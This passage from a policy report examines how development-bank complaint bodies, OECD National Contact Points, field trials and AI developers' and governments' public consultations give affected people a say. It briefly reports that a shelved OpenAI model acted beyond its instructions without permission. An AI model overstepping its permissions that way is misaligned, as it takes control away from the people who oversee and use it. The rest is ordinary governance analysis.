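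Bradlow and Hunter, who helped establish the Panel, consider its record mixed. They count a complaint about a road project in Uganda among the successes. Residents said that road workers had sexually abused girls, and the Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015. It later strengthened its rules on gender-based violence across its projects.

A borrower with other sources of money can escape this pressure. In 1999 the Bank's directors provisionally approved a plan to resettle about 58,000 poor farmers in a part of China's Qinghai province that Tibetan and Mongolian herders used. After a complaint, the Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies and doubted that people there could speak freely. When the directors asked for further review in 2000, China withdrew its request and said it would pay for the project itself. The complaint changed what the Bank did, but without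 Bank funding the herders lost the protection of its policies.

CAO offers two routes for complaints about IFC projects. In dispute resolution, a mediator helps the community and the company negotiate. In a compliance investigation, CAO examines whether IFC followed its environmental and social policies and whether any breach is connected to harm. If it finds problems, IFC's managers write an action plan, the Board decides whether to approve it, and CAO monitors what IFC does. CAO can recommend compensation but cannot order it.

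### What complainants have received

The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman has handled more than 235 cases in over 60 countries since 1999. In the year to June 2025 it received 45 complaints, nearly twice as many as the year before. It ruled on 39 of them and accepted 12. Many of the rejected complaints repeated earlier ones about the same project, so the low acceptance rate does not show that most complaints were baseless.

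CAO closed 18 cases that year, five of them after the two sides had carried out a negotiated agreement. It was still monitoring other agreements, including one in Guinea, where families displaced by a gold mine complained in 2017 and reached a final settlement in September 2024. The settlement included individual compensation and a fund for local projects. IFC had financed a bank that lent to the mine's owner, so IFC's conditions applied to a company it had no contract with.

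In Togo, the construction of a container terminal ended many people's work at the port of Lomé. Kodjo Abotsi, who loaded sand there, learned in December 2010 that he would have to stop. He and more than 400 others complained in 2018. Only 160 of them were still taking part when the company agreed in October 2023 to provide food packs, a year's health insurance and support for new livelihoods. CAO counted 90 people whose livelihoods were restored. The complainants did influence what the company did, but by then the terminal was already operating.

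Investigations lead to commitments more often than to remedies. CAO found that 88 per cent of its recommendations entered IFC's action plans, but that IFC and its clients had fully implemented only 17 per cent of the commitments made for individual projects. Some of those plans were only a few months old, so the second figure should rise. Janine Ferretti, then CAO's director-general, called the difference between the two figures a "remedy gap".

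CAO can also close a case because it no longer expects IFC to act. In 2013, CAO found serious gaps in IFC's supervision of the Tata Mundra coal power plant in India. Local people sued IFC in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that IFC did not have absolute immunity, but lower courts later dismissed the claim on other grounds. CAO stopped monitoring the case in 2025, with the complaints about health, livelihoods and the environment still unresolved.

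IFC loses most of its power over a company when it sells its shares or the company repays its loan. In 2017, communities near coal plants in the Philippines complained about a bank, partly owned by IFC, that had financed the plants. CAO found in 2022 that IFC had not made sure the plants would meet its standards. IFC sold its last shares in the bank in 2025, and the communities are still seeking a remedy, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope* (2026). Also in 2025, IFC adopted an approach to "responsible exit", partly in response to CAO's advice, but it still has little leverage over companies it has already left.

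### A board overrules its complaint body

Eighteen Cambodians complained in 2022 about microlenders that IFC had financed, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The lenders had pressed borrowers to repay debts they could not afford. Complainants described losing land and going hungry, and some families said their children had left school to help pay. CAO investigated IFC's investments in six lenders and concluded that IFC had failed to properly assess the risks to vulnerable borrowers.

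IFC's managers argued that its environmental and social standards covered what borrowers did with a loan, such as clearing a forest, while separate consumer principles covered how a lender sold the loan and collected the debt. CAO disagreed, but in June 2026 IFC's Board sided with the managers and declared that there had been no breach of policy.

The Board rejected the finding behind the complaint but still approved a special plan for the 18 borrowers. IFC promised to hire a local facilitator to help them get easier repayment terms, and to support a new financial ombudsman in Cambodia (IFC, 2026). The complaint therefore changed what IFC did, but the Board called the help exceptional, which makes it a poor precedent for other borrowers.

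Those borrowers also lost access to the procedure, because the Board told CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to accept no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. CAO (2026) lists ten related cases, nine in Cambodia and one in Rwanda. During a review of IFC's standards, the directors will decide whether to cover such complaints in future. The Board had interpreted the rule, closed the route for challenging its interpretation, and kept the power to rewrite the rule. Anthropic is in a similar position when it interprets the threshold that determines whether it needs an external review.

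Ferretti announced her resignation the day after the Board published its decision, writing in *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti* (2026) that she had decided to leave "in the wake of the Board's decision". Human Rights Watch accused IFC of deflecting its responsibilities. A complaint body should not be free to invent standards, and IFC had an arguable point about what its policy covered, but an independent tribunal could have settled that question more credibly than directors who oversee the investments.

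The Board had approved the special plan two weeks after the World Bank Group decided to merge CAO, the Inspection Panel and a separate mediation service. The World Bank (2026) says the single body will be simpler for complainants to use and will not weaken existing protections. Campaigners told ICIJ (2026), a network of investigative journalists, that they feared the merger would reduce oversight of IFC. Bradlow and Hunter had recommended keeping investigation separate from mediation. They wanted a panel of three to lead the investigators, on the grounds that three people can resist pressure from management better than one. The Boards chose a single head instead and appointed Woochong Um in November 2026, according to CAO.

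### Complaints to the OECD's National Contact Points

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises reach many more companies than World Bank Group lending does, since most companies, including frontier AI developers, do not borrow from the Group. Through the Guidelines, governments make recommendations to companies on subjects such as human rights, consumer protection and technology, and recommend that they engage meaningfully with people affected by their activities. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy states, but some non-members have also adopted the Guidelines.

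Each of the 52 participating governments must have a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints. Any interested person or organisation from any country can complain about a company that operates in or from the office's country. The market trader in the Malawian example could therefore complain to the American office about a Californian developer, even though Malawi has not adopted the Guidelines. This would give her a forum that the Declaration on the Right to Development does not provide.

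The office first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers mediation and later publishes a statement, which can include recommendations. Some offices also rule on whether the company observed the Guidelines, though the US office has traditionally declined to. No office can force a company to negotiate, pay compensation or follow its recommendations.

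In April 2021, an international alliance of drivers complained to the Dutch office about pay and how Uber blocked drivers from its app. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the office found that Uber had not observed the Guidelines, partly because it had not involved drivers enough in decisions that affected their rights and working conditions. The office recommended changes and promised to follow up after a year. The drivers won an official finding on participation, but it came four years after they complained, and Uber had no legal duty to act on it.

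Governments can attach consequences to the statements their National Contact Points issue. In 2015, Canada withdrew trade support from China Gold, a Vancouver mining company, after it declined to discuss a complaint about a mine in Tibet. Exporters that need a government's credit or diplomatic help therefore have a reason to take its National Contact Point seriously, while other companies can treat a critical statement mainly as a reputational problem.

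The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports 120 new complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record. The offices closed 56 complaints that year, 30 of which they had accepted. They had accepted 86 per cent of the closed complaints from campaign groups but only 39 per cent of those from individuals, so the trader may have a better chance if an organisation helps her.

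Acceptance does not guarantee a remedy. Of the complaints closed in 2025, 54 per cent had been accepted, and the OECD reports that a smaller share reached agreement than in earlier years. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that follows the system, examined 250 complaints from the system's first fifteen years in *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015). It judged that 14 per cent had brought some beneficial result and 1 per cent had directly improved conditions for the people harmed. These figures are old and come from an organisation that wants stronger rules. OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) credits many complaints with contributing to remedy or changing business practices, but still calls for binding regulation.

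Nobody appears to have used the procedure yet to challenge a decision to train or release a frontier model. Thirteen of the complaints in 2025 concerned the information and communication sector, which includes AI companies, social media and other businesses. The OECD adopted guidance on responsible AI in 2026, which should make it easier for complainants to say what a developer ought to have done.

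People may be able to bring complaints against Chinese developers under the Guidelines, even though China has not adopted them. Two French members of parliament were able to complain to the French office about Shein, a fashion retailer founded in China and based in Singapore, because it sold clothes in France. The office ruled against Shein in September 2025 after mediation failed, and Shein disputed the office's analysis. A complainant could try the same approach against a Chinese AI company that offered its model in France.

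### What field trials have measured

Complaints provide little evidence of what participation achieves when a project goes normally. Researchers have tested the effects of participation by randomly choosing which places get a participatory process and comparing them with places that do not. The places without the process serve as a baseline, which most frontier AI decisions lack.

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, studied 49 Indonesian villages choosing local projects, such as roads and wells, under a programme that the World Bank helped to fund. Some villages chose at meetings attended mainly by local representatives, and in the others all adults could vote. In both groups, smaller meetings had drawn up the list of proposals in the same way.

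*Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson, 2009) studied 50 rural health centres in Uganda. In the communities served by half of the centres, local organisations gave residents a report on the quality of care. Residents and staff then met separately and together and agreed on improvements, which the community was left to monitor. *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability* (Raffler, Posner and Parkerson, 2019) tested a closely modelled programme with 376 health centres and more than 14,000 households.

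Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) studied 236 villages in Sierra Leone for *Reshaping Institutions*. Half received grants for local projects and months of help from facilitators who encouraged women and young people to take part in decisions. To see whether habits had changed, the researchers later offered every village a choice between two gifts and watched who spoke and who decided. *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, which they wrote with Maarten Voors, measured the results eleven years after the programme began.

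| Trial | Satisfaction | Decisions and conduct | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olken, Indonesia | Much higher where villagers voted | Mostly similar projects; some sign that women's choices went to poorer areas | Villagers expected greater benefits |
| Björkman and Svensson, Uganda | Not a main result | Staff appeared to work harder | After a year, a third fewer deaths among young children and 20 per cent more outpatient visits |
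| Raffler and colleagues, Uganda | Slightly higher | Slightly better treatment | No effect on visits or child deaths |
| Casey and colleagues, Sierra Leone | Not a main result | No lasting change in who took part or how villages decided | Better local facilities and more trade |
| Sierra Leone after eleven years | Not a main result | Modest improvement in local institutions | Gains in facilities and trade persisted |

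Olken's result is a reason to be cautious about judging a consultation by how its participants feel. The villagers who voted were far happier with the outcome, although the vote changed little about what their village built. They may have been right to value a fair procedure for its own sake. But an AI developer could win the same goodwill by letting the public vote on a list of options while barely changing its plans. Olken did not test what would have happened if the voters had also controlled the list.

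The two Ugandan trials conflict on the most important outcome. Child mortality in Uganda fell considerably between the trials, which may have left less for monitoring to improve, and the organisations in the first trial may have been unusually committed. The difference may also be due to chance, since the first trial was much smaller, and the later trial deserves more weight for that reason. Raffler and colleagues also found no evidence that monitoring by residents had caused even the small improvement in treatment. Informing people about a service and inviting them to complain was apparently not enough to make them an effective check on its staff.

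The villages in Sierra Leone clearly benefited, but probably more from the combination of money and organised local projects than from a change in who held power. The trial cannot separate these effects because the same villages received both the grants and the facilitators. Casey and colleagues published their list of tests in advance and showed that, without it, they could have selected results that made the programme look like either a success or a failure at reforming village institutions. An AI developer that evaluates its own consultation could select results in the same way unless it announces beforehand what it will measure.

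*Skill versus Voice in Local Development* (2023) reports a further experiment in the same villages, comparing participation with expertise. Casey and colleagues invited villages to compete for infrastructure grants and encouraged some to hand the work to residents who had done well in a short test of relevant skills. This worked better than leaving the work to the chiefs and better than the earlier effort to make decisions more inclusive. The finding supports leaving technical work to capable people, but it does not establish which project a village should want or how much risk from an AI model the public should accept.

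### What could carry over to frontier AI

Funding conditions could work for AI if the funder had something a developer needed and could not easily get elsewhere. Private investors supply most of frontier developers' capital, but they profit from an early release, so they have little reason to demand that developers hear the public first. The funder in the earlier hypothetical example, whose condition changed a developer's calculation, has no obvious counterpart in AI yet.

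Governments have better opportunities to require public consultation. They buy AI for defence, health and administration, and a ministry could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had consulted the public on its safety thresholds. They also influence access to computing power through electricity connections, planning permission, export licences for advanced chips and, in some countries, public supercomputers. A condition on any of these would apply before a developer had trained its next model, when it would have more options than at release.

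Such a condition would need someone outside the company to check the evidence, since IFC's experience in Jordan suggests that funders can overlook missing consultation when they want a project to proceed. It would also need to remain enforceable after the contract ends, so a government could withhold part of its payment until the developer had dealt with complaints. A developer might respond by building in a country with fewer conditions, much as China funded the Qinghai project itself. That would be harder if several large customers imposed the same condition.

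General-purpose AI models lack other features of development projects. A dam has a site, and officials can list the households it will flood. The complainants in Lomé had worked at the same port and could choose people to negotiate for them. People harmed by a general-purpose model may never meet or learn that they share a cause. Free, prior and informed consent would be unworkable for an ordinary model release, because nobody could say whose agreement was enough.

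Consent could still work for narrower decisions. If a developer wanted to train a model on an Indigenous people's stories or recorded speech, the community could often name its own representatives. Performance Standard 7 already requires IFC's clients to obtain consent before they use such knowledge commercially. A university, archive or public funder could put the same requirement into its licence for the data, and the developer would then need consent to use it.

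Complaint bodies, like courts, are too slow to deal with a single release. The Togolese case took seven years from complaint to closure, and the Uber complaint took four. A complaint body for AI could do more about a developer's ongoing practices, such as how it tests in less common languages. It could also recommend changes to the next model while still deciding whether the last one had caused harm.

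Development banks could begin with the AI that their borrowers buy. If the World Bank lent Malawi money for a digital payment system, its existing standards would require the government to consult the people the project affected. The trader and a neighbour could ask for the system's fraud protection to be tested in Chichewa, and could complain to the Bank's new accountability body if officials ignored the request. The Bank could then withhold money until the tests took place. It would have no such leverage over the Californian developer, which could release its model to everyone else in the meantime.

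## Public consultations run by AI developers and governments

No lender requires frontier developers to consult the public, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all done so voluntarily since 2023, mostly asking how a chatbot should behave. Governments have also consulted on AI, and two of their consultations, in the United States and the European Union, came closer to the question of when a developer may release a model.

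### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratically deciding what rules AI systems should follow. Applicants chose from OpenAI's list of policy questions, which focused on model behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI offers grants for democratic experiments in AI system rules* (2023). OpenAI wrote in its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI*, that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". It added that the experiments were not, for now, meant to bind the company.

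OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams applied for the company's grants. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside specialists in democratic governance chose ten teams, with members from 12 countries. The teams combined people's answers in different ways. Inclusive.AI gave participants tokens to spread across several statements to show how strongly they felt. Collective Dialogues looked for guidelines that opposing groups could all support. More than 72 per cent of Democrats, of Republicans and of independents supported each guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information.

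The grant recipients ran into several problems when consulting the public. Many found that opinions changed often, even from day to day, so a single survey could mislead. Some found that people they recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. A team from Rappler, a news organisation in the Philippines, had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition tools handled those languages badly. A developer that used such tools for a global consultation would understand English speakers better than others.

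OpenAI had promised to learn from the experiments, and it set up the Collective Alignment team to continue them. The team was to build a system for collecting public views and using them to shape the company's models. It took another year and a half to report on a trial of the full process.

### What 1,000 people changed in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's trial concerned its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. By February 2025 OpenAI was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), which OpenAI published in August, gives the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people.

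The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI selected requests to a chatbot on which people might reasonably disagree, and gave each participant between five and twenty of them, each with four possible answers. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. OpenAI did not ask them to comment on the Spec itself.

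To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Spec's rules. People's rankings matched the model's about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of public approval than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that it had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model's rankings may have matched people's because of that training, whatever the Spec said. OpenAI could have tested this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. The figure would also mean less if OpenAI counted agreement by comparing answers two at a time, because random guessing would then have scored 50 per cent.

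OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. In one version, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. In the other, a model drafted the changes and tested which ones would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated version missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether any of the amendments expressed what they had meant.

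OpenAI staff decided which proposals to adopt by weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. The company warned that it was less likely to change the rules with the most authority over a model. It adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, reproduces one adopted amendment. The earlier text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics. The new text allowed political content for a broad or unspecified audience, on the same condition, and made clear that this included content about a specific politician or party. The amendment removed an ambiguity but changed the policy little. Still, outsiders can compare the two texts and examine the survey data OpenAI published,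 so this is fairly good evidence that participants had some influence.

Respondents had less success with more substantial requests. Many favoured letting models tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. Many also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company postponed that change pending more research and product work. OpenAI had intended to allow erotica before the survey, so the idea cannot have come from respondents. Two months later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would permit erotica for verified adults from December, but the company missed that date.

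OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content. Survey participants had judged answers one at a time, and nobody had asked them to consider how millions of personalised messages might affect an election. But OpenAI had designed the survey that way. A group that had heard evidence about political targeting and discussed it might have reached OpenAI's conclusion on its own, or found a better rule.

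OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback has led to many changes since the Spec's first version. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The article distinguishes the Spec from the Preparedness Framework, which covers the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require. The 2025 survey did not cover that framework.

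The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra makes the survey's limits clearer. One of the model's faults was doing too much without permission, and the Spec does address how far a model should act on its own. But OpenAI had asked participants which of four answers they preferred, not how often a model could exceed its instructions and still be fit for release.

OpenAI has also invited the public to email comments on its proposals for sharing the benefits of AI, and offered research grants, according to *OpenAI industrial policy for the intelligence age*. The proposals are mainly about what society and governments should do as AI advances, and do not give anyone a say in which models OpenAI trains.

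### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a set of written principles that a model uses to judge and revise its own answers. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI, which asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The group roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region.

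The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Polis groups people by how they vote, which helps organisers find statements that otherwise opposed groups support. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, which the researchers reduced to 75 principles by removing duplicates and keeping those with broad support. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on AI and legal theory, the public's text overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The public's text emphasised objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

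Anthropic trained one model on a constitution based on the public's statements and another on its own constitution. No other developer's exercise had as good a baseline for comparison. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on standard tests such as mathematics. The researchers had edited the public's statements, so their edits may account for some of the difference.

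These were research models, and Anthropic had not promised to use the public's constitution in its products. But when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. The change was small, but it reached a product that millions of people used. In January 2026 the company replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, written by its staff with comments from outside experts. It would now be difficult to work out how much of Claude's behaviour comes from the 1,000 Americans' input.

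A panel drawn from one country also leaves out most of the people a model affects. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a 2023 study by Durmus and colleagues, which found that language models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the United States and some European and South American countries. Even a representative panel of Americans cannot correct this skew.

In March 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of interviews that Claude conducted with about 81,000 of its users in 159 countries about what they hoped for and feared from AI. No other exercise described here reached nearly as many people. But the interviews included only people who already used Claude, and Anthropic did not tie them to a particular decision that the answers could change.

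### Meta's community forums

In October 2023, Meta held a forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The 1,545 participants, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, read briefing material, talked in small groups online and put questions to experts. Stanford measured their opinions before and after the forum.

Meta asked participants what principles should govern chatbots, including whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations and how human it should seem. Most were willing to let chatbots use past conversations and seem human, as long as users knew about it. Meta treated the results as advice and did not commit to following them.

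The effect of the advice is unclear. Meta had launched chatbots with celebrities' faces the month before the forum, so it had already taken a position on human-like chatbots. It withdrew those characters in 2024, but they had also been unpopular, and nothing connects the withdrawal to the forum. Meta later held another forum, on AI agents, with participants in countries including India, Nigeria and South Africa. It included people whom developers usually overlook, but they again discussed how a product should behave.

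### Three governments ask for comments

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined formal consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They looked at how each government publicised its consultation, what it gave people to read, who replied and whether officials showed they had used the replies. They placed each government on a scale, similar in purpose to Arnstein's ladder, that runs from informing the public to letting it decide.

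The American consultation, on rules for releasing model weights, is the most relevant to frontier AI. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, asked about the risks and benefits of letting developers publish the weights of their most capable models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A developer cannot take them back once others have downloaded them.

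The agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. It received 326 submissions in five weeks, about three-quarters of them from individuals. Anonymous contributors strongly favoured open AI systems. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials had tried to reach people outside the usual policy circles.

In July 2024 the NTIA recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now. Supporters of openness got much of what they had asked for, but their comments may not have been the reason. Aaronson and Moreno found that the agency's report did not show how the comments had influenced it, and officials may have reached the same conclusion from the technical evidence.

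Colombia consulted the public on a national roadmap for the ethical adoption of AI. The science ministry completed a draft two days before it opened the consultation, did not attach the draft to its announcement, and allowed just over a week for replies. It received 73 replies, more than half from academics. Six days after the deadline, it published the final roadmap and said that citizens' comments had improved it. The ministry later told researchers that its staff had analysed the comments carefully and used the relevant ones. But the final text kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. The ministry may have made small edits but could hardly have reconsidered its approach in six days.

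The Australian government published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in June 2023, allowed two months for comments, and held roundtables and an online town hall that 345 people attended. It received 510 submissions. Public interest may have been unusually high because, during those months, an inquiry reported on "Robodebt", an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients.

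In January 2024 the Australian government published a summary of its consultation and its response, which included setting up a temporary group of experts to advise on safeguards. Submissions had called for specialist oversight. The group closed in September 2024. The consultation also led the government to propose mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it dropped that plan and chose to rely mainly on existing laws.

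Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems right for Colombia but somewhat harsh on Australia, since their evidence includes a measure that the Australian government explained by referring to the comments. They also measured what officials said about the comments rather than the comments' influence.

The study also criticises the low turnout, roughly one reply for every 50,000 people in Australia, 700,000 in Colombia and one million in the United States. More replies would not necessarily have helped. The White House received over 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, but people who choose to comment are not a cross-section of the public, however many there are. Most of the study's eight recommendations are about attracting and preparing more participants, but its advice that officials show how they responded would do more to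 reveal whether participation had any effect.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union has consulted most directly on how developers should decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Its AI Act places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and companies can follow a code of practice to show that they meet those duties. The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires developers to define in advance how much risk they will accept and not to go ahead with a model whose risks exceed that level.

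The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups, commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Most took part because of their profession or organisation, so the consultation involved interested parties more than the general public. The Commission published the final code in July 2025.

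The treatment of discrimination shows how the text moved. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers had to assess. The third draft moved it, with other risks to fundamental rights, to a list that developers could choose to consider. Campaign groups objected strongly. The final code kept a short mandatory list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
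- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

But it also directed developers to consider fundamental rights when looking for further systemic risks, which restored part of what the critics had lost.

Their objections probably contributed, since the change went in the direction they wanted and came soon after they complained. But the drafters explained their revisions in general terms and did not reply to each comment, so the change cannot be traced to particular participants. Companies were also pressing for a shorter and less demanding code. The developers had separate workshops with the drafters, and the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained that this gave them privileged access.

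Participants in the EU process commented on a text with legal consequences. A company may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but it must then show the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. People who influenced the text can therefore rely on more than the reputational pressure that supports a company's voluntary policy. The legal consequences also give companies a reason to try hard to influence the text themselves.

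### A citizens' panel in Belgium

Belgium tried to avoid hearing mainly from insiders by choosing participants at random. While it held the presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2024, its government brought together 60 residents for three weekends to discuss AI. They heard from experts and agreed on a set of messages about how the EU should approach the technology, which the organisers promised to pass on to policymakers.

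A panel like this can represent the public far better than an open call for comments, because its members do not select themselves, and it can study a subject in more depth than a survey allows. But EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the Belgian panel first met. Its members could still give useful advice on how to apply the law or what to do next, but they had no real chance to change the most important European decision on AI. The Aarhus Convention requires governments to consult while all options are open, and a panel on the AI Act would have had to start at least a year earlier to meet that standard.

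### How ordinary AI companies consult people

Most companies that build AI do not hold public forums. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official guidance on involving people with what companies do. It draws on an analysis of 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations (including the OECD and UN bodies), a survey of 130 people who work on commercial AI, and interviews with ten of them.

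Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended participation as a way to share decision-making power more evenly. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave the agency of affected people as a reason for involving anyone. They were much more likely to mention understanding people's needs or making a product easier to use. While 28 per cent said their system affected the general public, only 4 per cent had involved the public. Similarly, 32 per cent said their system affected people who didn't use it, and 11 per cent had involved such people.

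Companies also consulted outsiders late, most often through prototype trials and usability tests held after managers had decided what the product was for. None of the ten interviewees described choosing a system's purpose with its users or others it would affect. One reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", and eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their employer's commercial interests.

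Kallina and colleagues found no significant evidence that companies were more likely to involve members of the public when they expected their system to affect them. That result is uncertain because 4 per cent of the 130 respondents is only about five people, too few to reveal a modest difference. The respondents also worked in many kinds of commercial AI and were not a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did at least recruit members of the public, but their exercises had the same timing problem, because people were judging the behaviour of products whose purpose the companies had already chosen.

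### Do the exercises lend legitimacy without giving up power?

Critics suspect that companies consult the public mainly to look accountable. Journalists raised this suspicion early about OpenAI's grants, for example in VentureBeat's *Is OpenAI's moonshot to integrate democracy into AI tech more than PR*. The critics could be right even if a company's researchers sincerely want to hear from the public, because the company can still gain a reputation for openness while keeping every important decision to itself.

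In its account of the 2025 survey, OpenAI calls "increasing legitimacy" for how it shapes its models a key goal. That goal is fine if the legitimacy is deserved, but people can come to trust a process that gives them very little. Two of the teams OpenAI funded found that taking part in a discussion made people more confident that the public could help guide AI. Those participants may have valued the experience more than its effect justified, like the Indonesian villagers who were happier after a vote that barely changed what they built.

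*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) helps explain what the critics think is missing by distinguishing between aligning a system with people's preferences and giving people collective control over it. Control depends on who takes part at which stage, which design choices are open to them, and how their views affect the result. The paper argues that the public's role should extend to the infrastructure and objectives of AI systems. On that view, a company could match its chatbot perfectly to public preferences without giving the public any control over it.

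OpenAI's main reply is that its work is an early experiment. It openly lists the survey's weaknesses, including the small sample, the English requirement and doubt about whether such an automated process can be legitimate. The reply was fair in 2023, when nobody knew how to run such an exercise across many countries, but it has become less convincing. OpenAI wrote at the outset that deployment decisions needed strong public oversight. It has since released several generations of models, and none of the exercises described here gave the public a say in a deployment decision.

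OpenAI also argues that adopting whatever a survey favours would be irresponsible because the public cannot see all the risks. The example of political targeting supports this. But the public's limited view of the risks is a reason to give participants better information and to explain refusals, which OpenAI partly did. It does not justify letting a company choose all the questions, because people with no special knowledge can still judge how much risk they are willing to bear for someone else's product.

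The EU's code is evidence that thresholds and release standards can be discussed publicly, though a developer might object that they are too technical or too sensitive. Around a thousand participants commented on rules for assessing and releasing frontier models. Most were specialists, and an ordinary citizen would have needed help to follow the drafts. But a randomly chosen panel with time and expert advice, like Belgium's, could have discussed how much risk is acceptable and left the testing methods to others.

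The best reply to the charge is that the consultations have changed something. Anthropic added a principle to Claude's constitution, and OpenAI amended its Spec. These changes are real but demanded little of either company. A developer could answer its critics more fully by committing in advance to L2 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues propose, perhaps for a single safety threshold, and letting an outside body judge its reasons for any veto. A veto would then do some damage to the company's credibility.

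The table lists a change as documented only if outsiders can compare it with an earlier text or plan, or if the organiser attributed it to the consultation.

| Exercise | Decision at stake | People and countries | Prior commitment | Documented change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Methods for setting rules on model behaviour | 10 teams with members from 12 countries | To learn from the results, which were not binding | A new team at OpenAI |
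| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Principles for a research model | About 1,000 people in the United States | None to use the text in Claude | One principle added to Claude's constitution |
| Meta forum, 2023 | Principles for chatbots | 1,545 people in 4 countries | To treat the results as advice | None clearly traceable |
| OpenAI survey, 2025 | Wording of the Model Spec | More than 1,000 people in 19 countries | None to adopt the proposals | Clearer wording on political content, among other amendments |
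| Australian consultation, 2023 | National policy on safe and responsible AI | 510 submissions to one government | None to adopt the proposals | A temporary expert group |
| US consultation, 2024 | Whether to restrict the release of model weights | 326 submissions to one government | A report to the White House | None that the agency attributed to comments |
| Colombian consultation, 2024 | National AI roadmap | 73 submissions to one government | None to adopt the proposals | None identified in the final text |
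| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Rules for assessing and releasing the most capable models | Nearly 1,000 participants, mainly professionals and organisations | To take comments on successive drafts | Fundamental rights partly restored, for reasons outsiders cannot fully trace |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | Messages on the EU's approach to AI | 60 people in one country | To pass the messages on | None to the AI Act, which negotiators had already agreed |

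## International forums on AI and the place of poorer states in them

Companies and governments mostly consult the people they sell to or govern. Everyone else depends largely on their own government to speak for them abroad, and until recently many governments had no forum to discuss AI. In 2024, a UN advisory group found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives, according to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD). The seven included the OECD's AI principles, the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the first two international AI summits. Only the members of the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, had joined all seven.

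### What resolution 79/325 created

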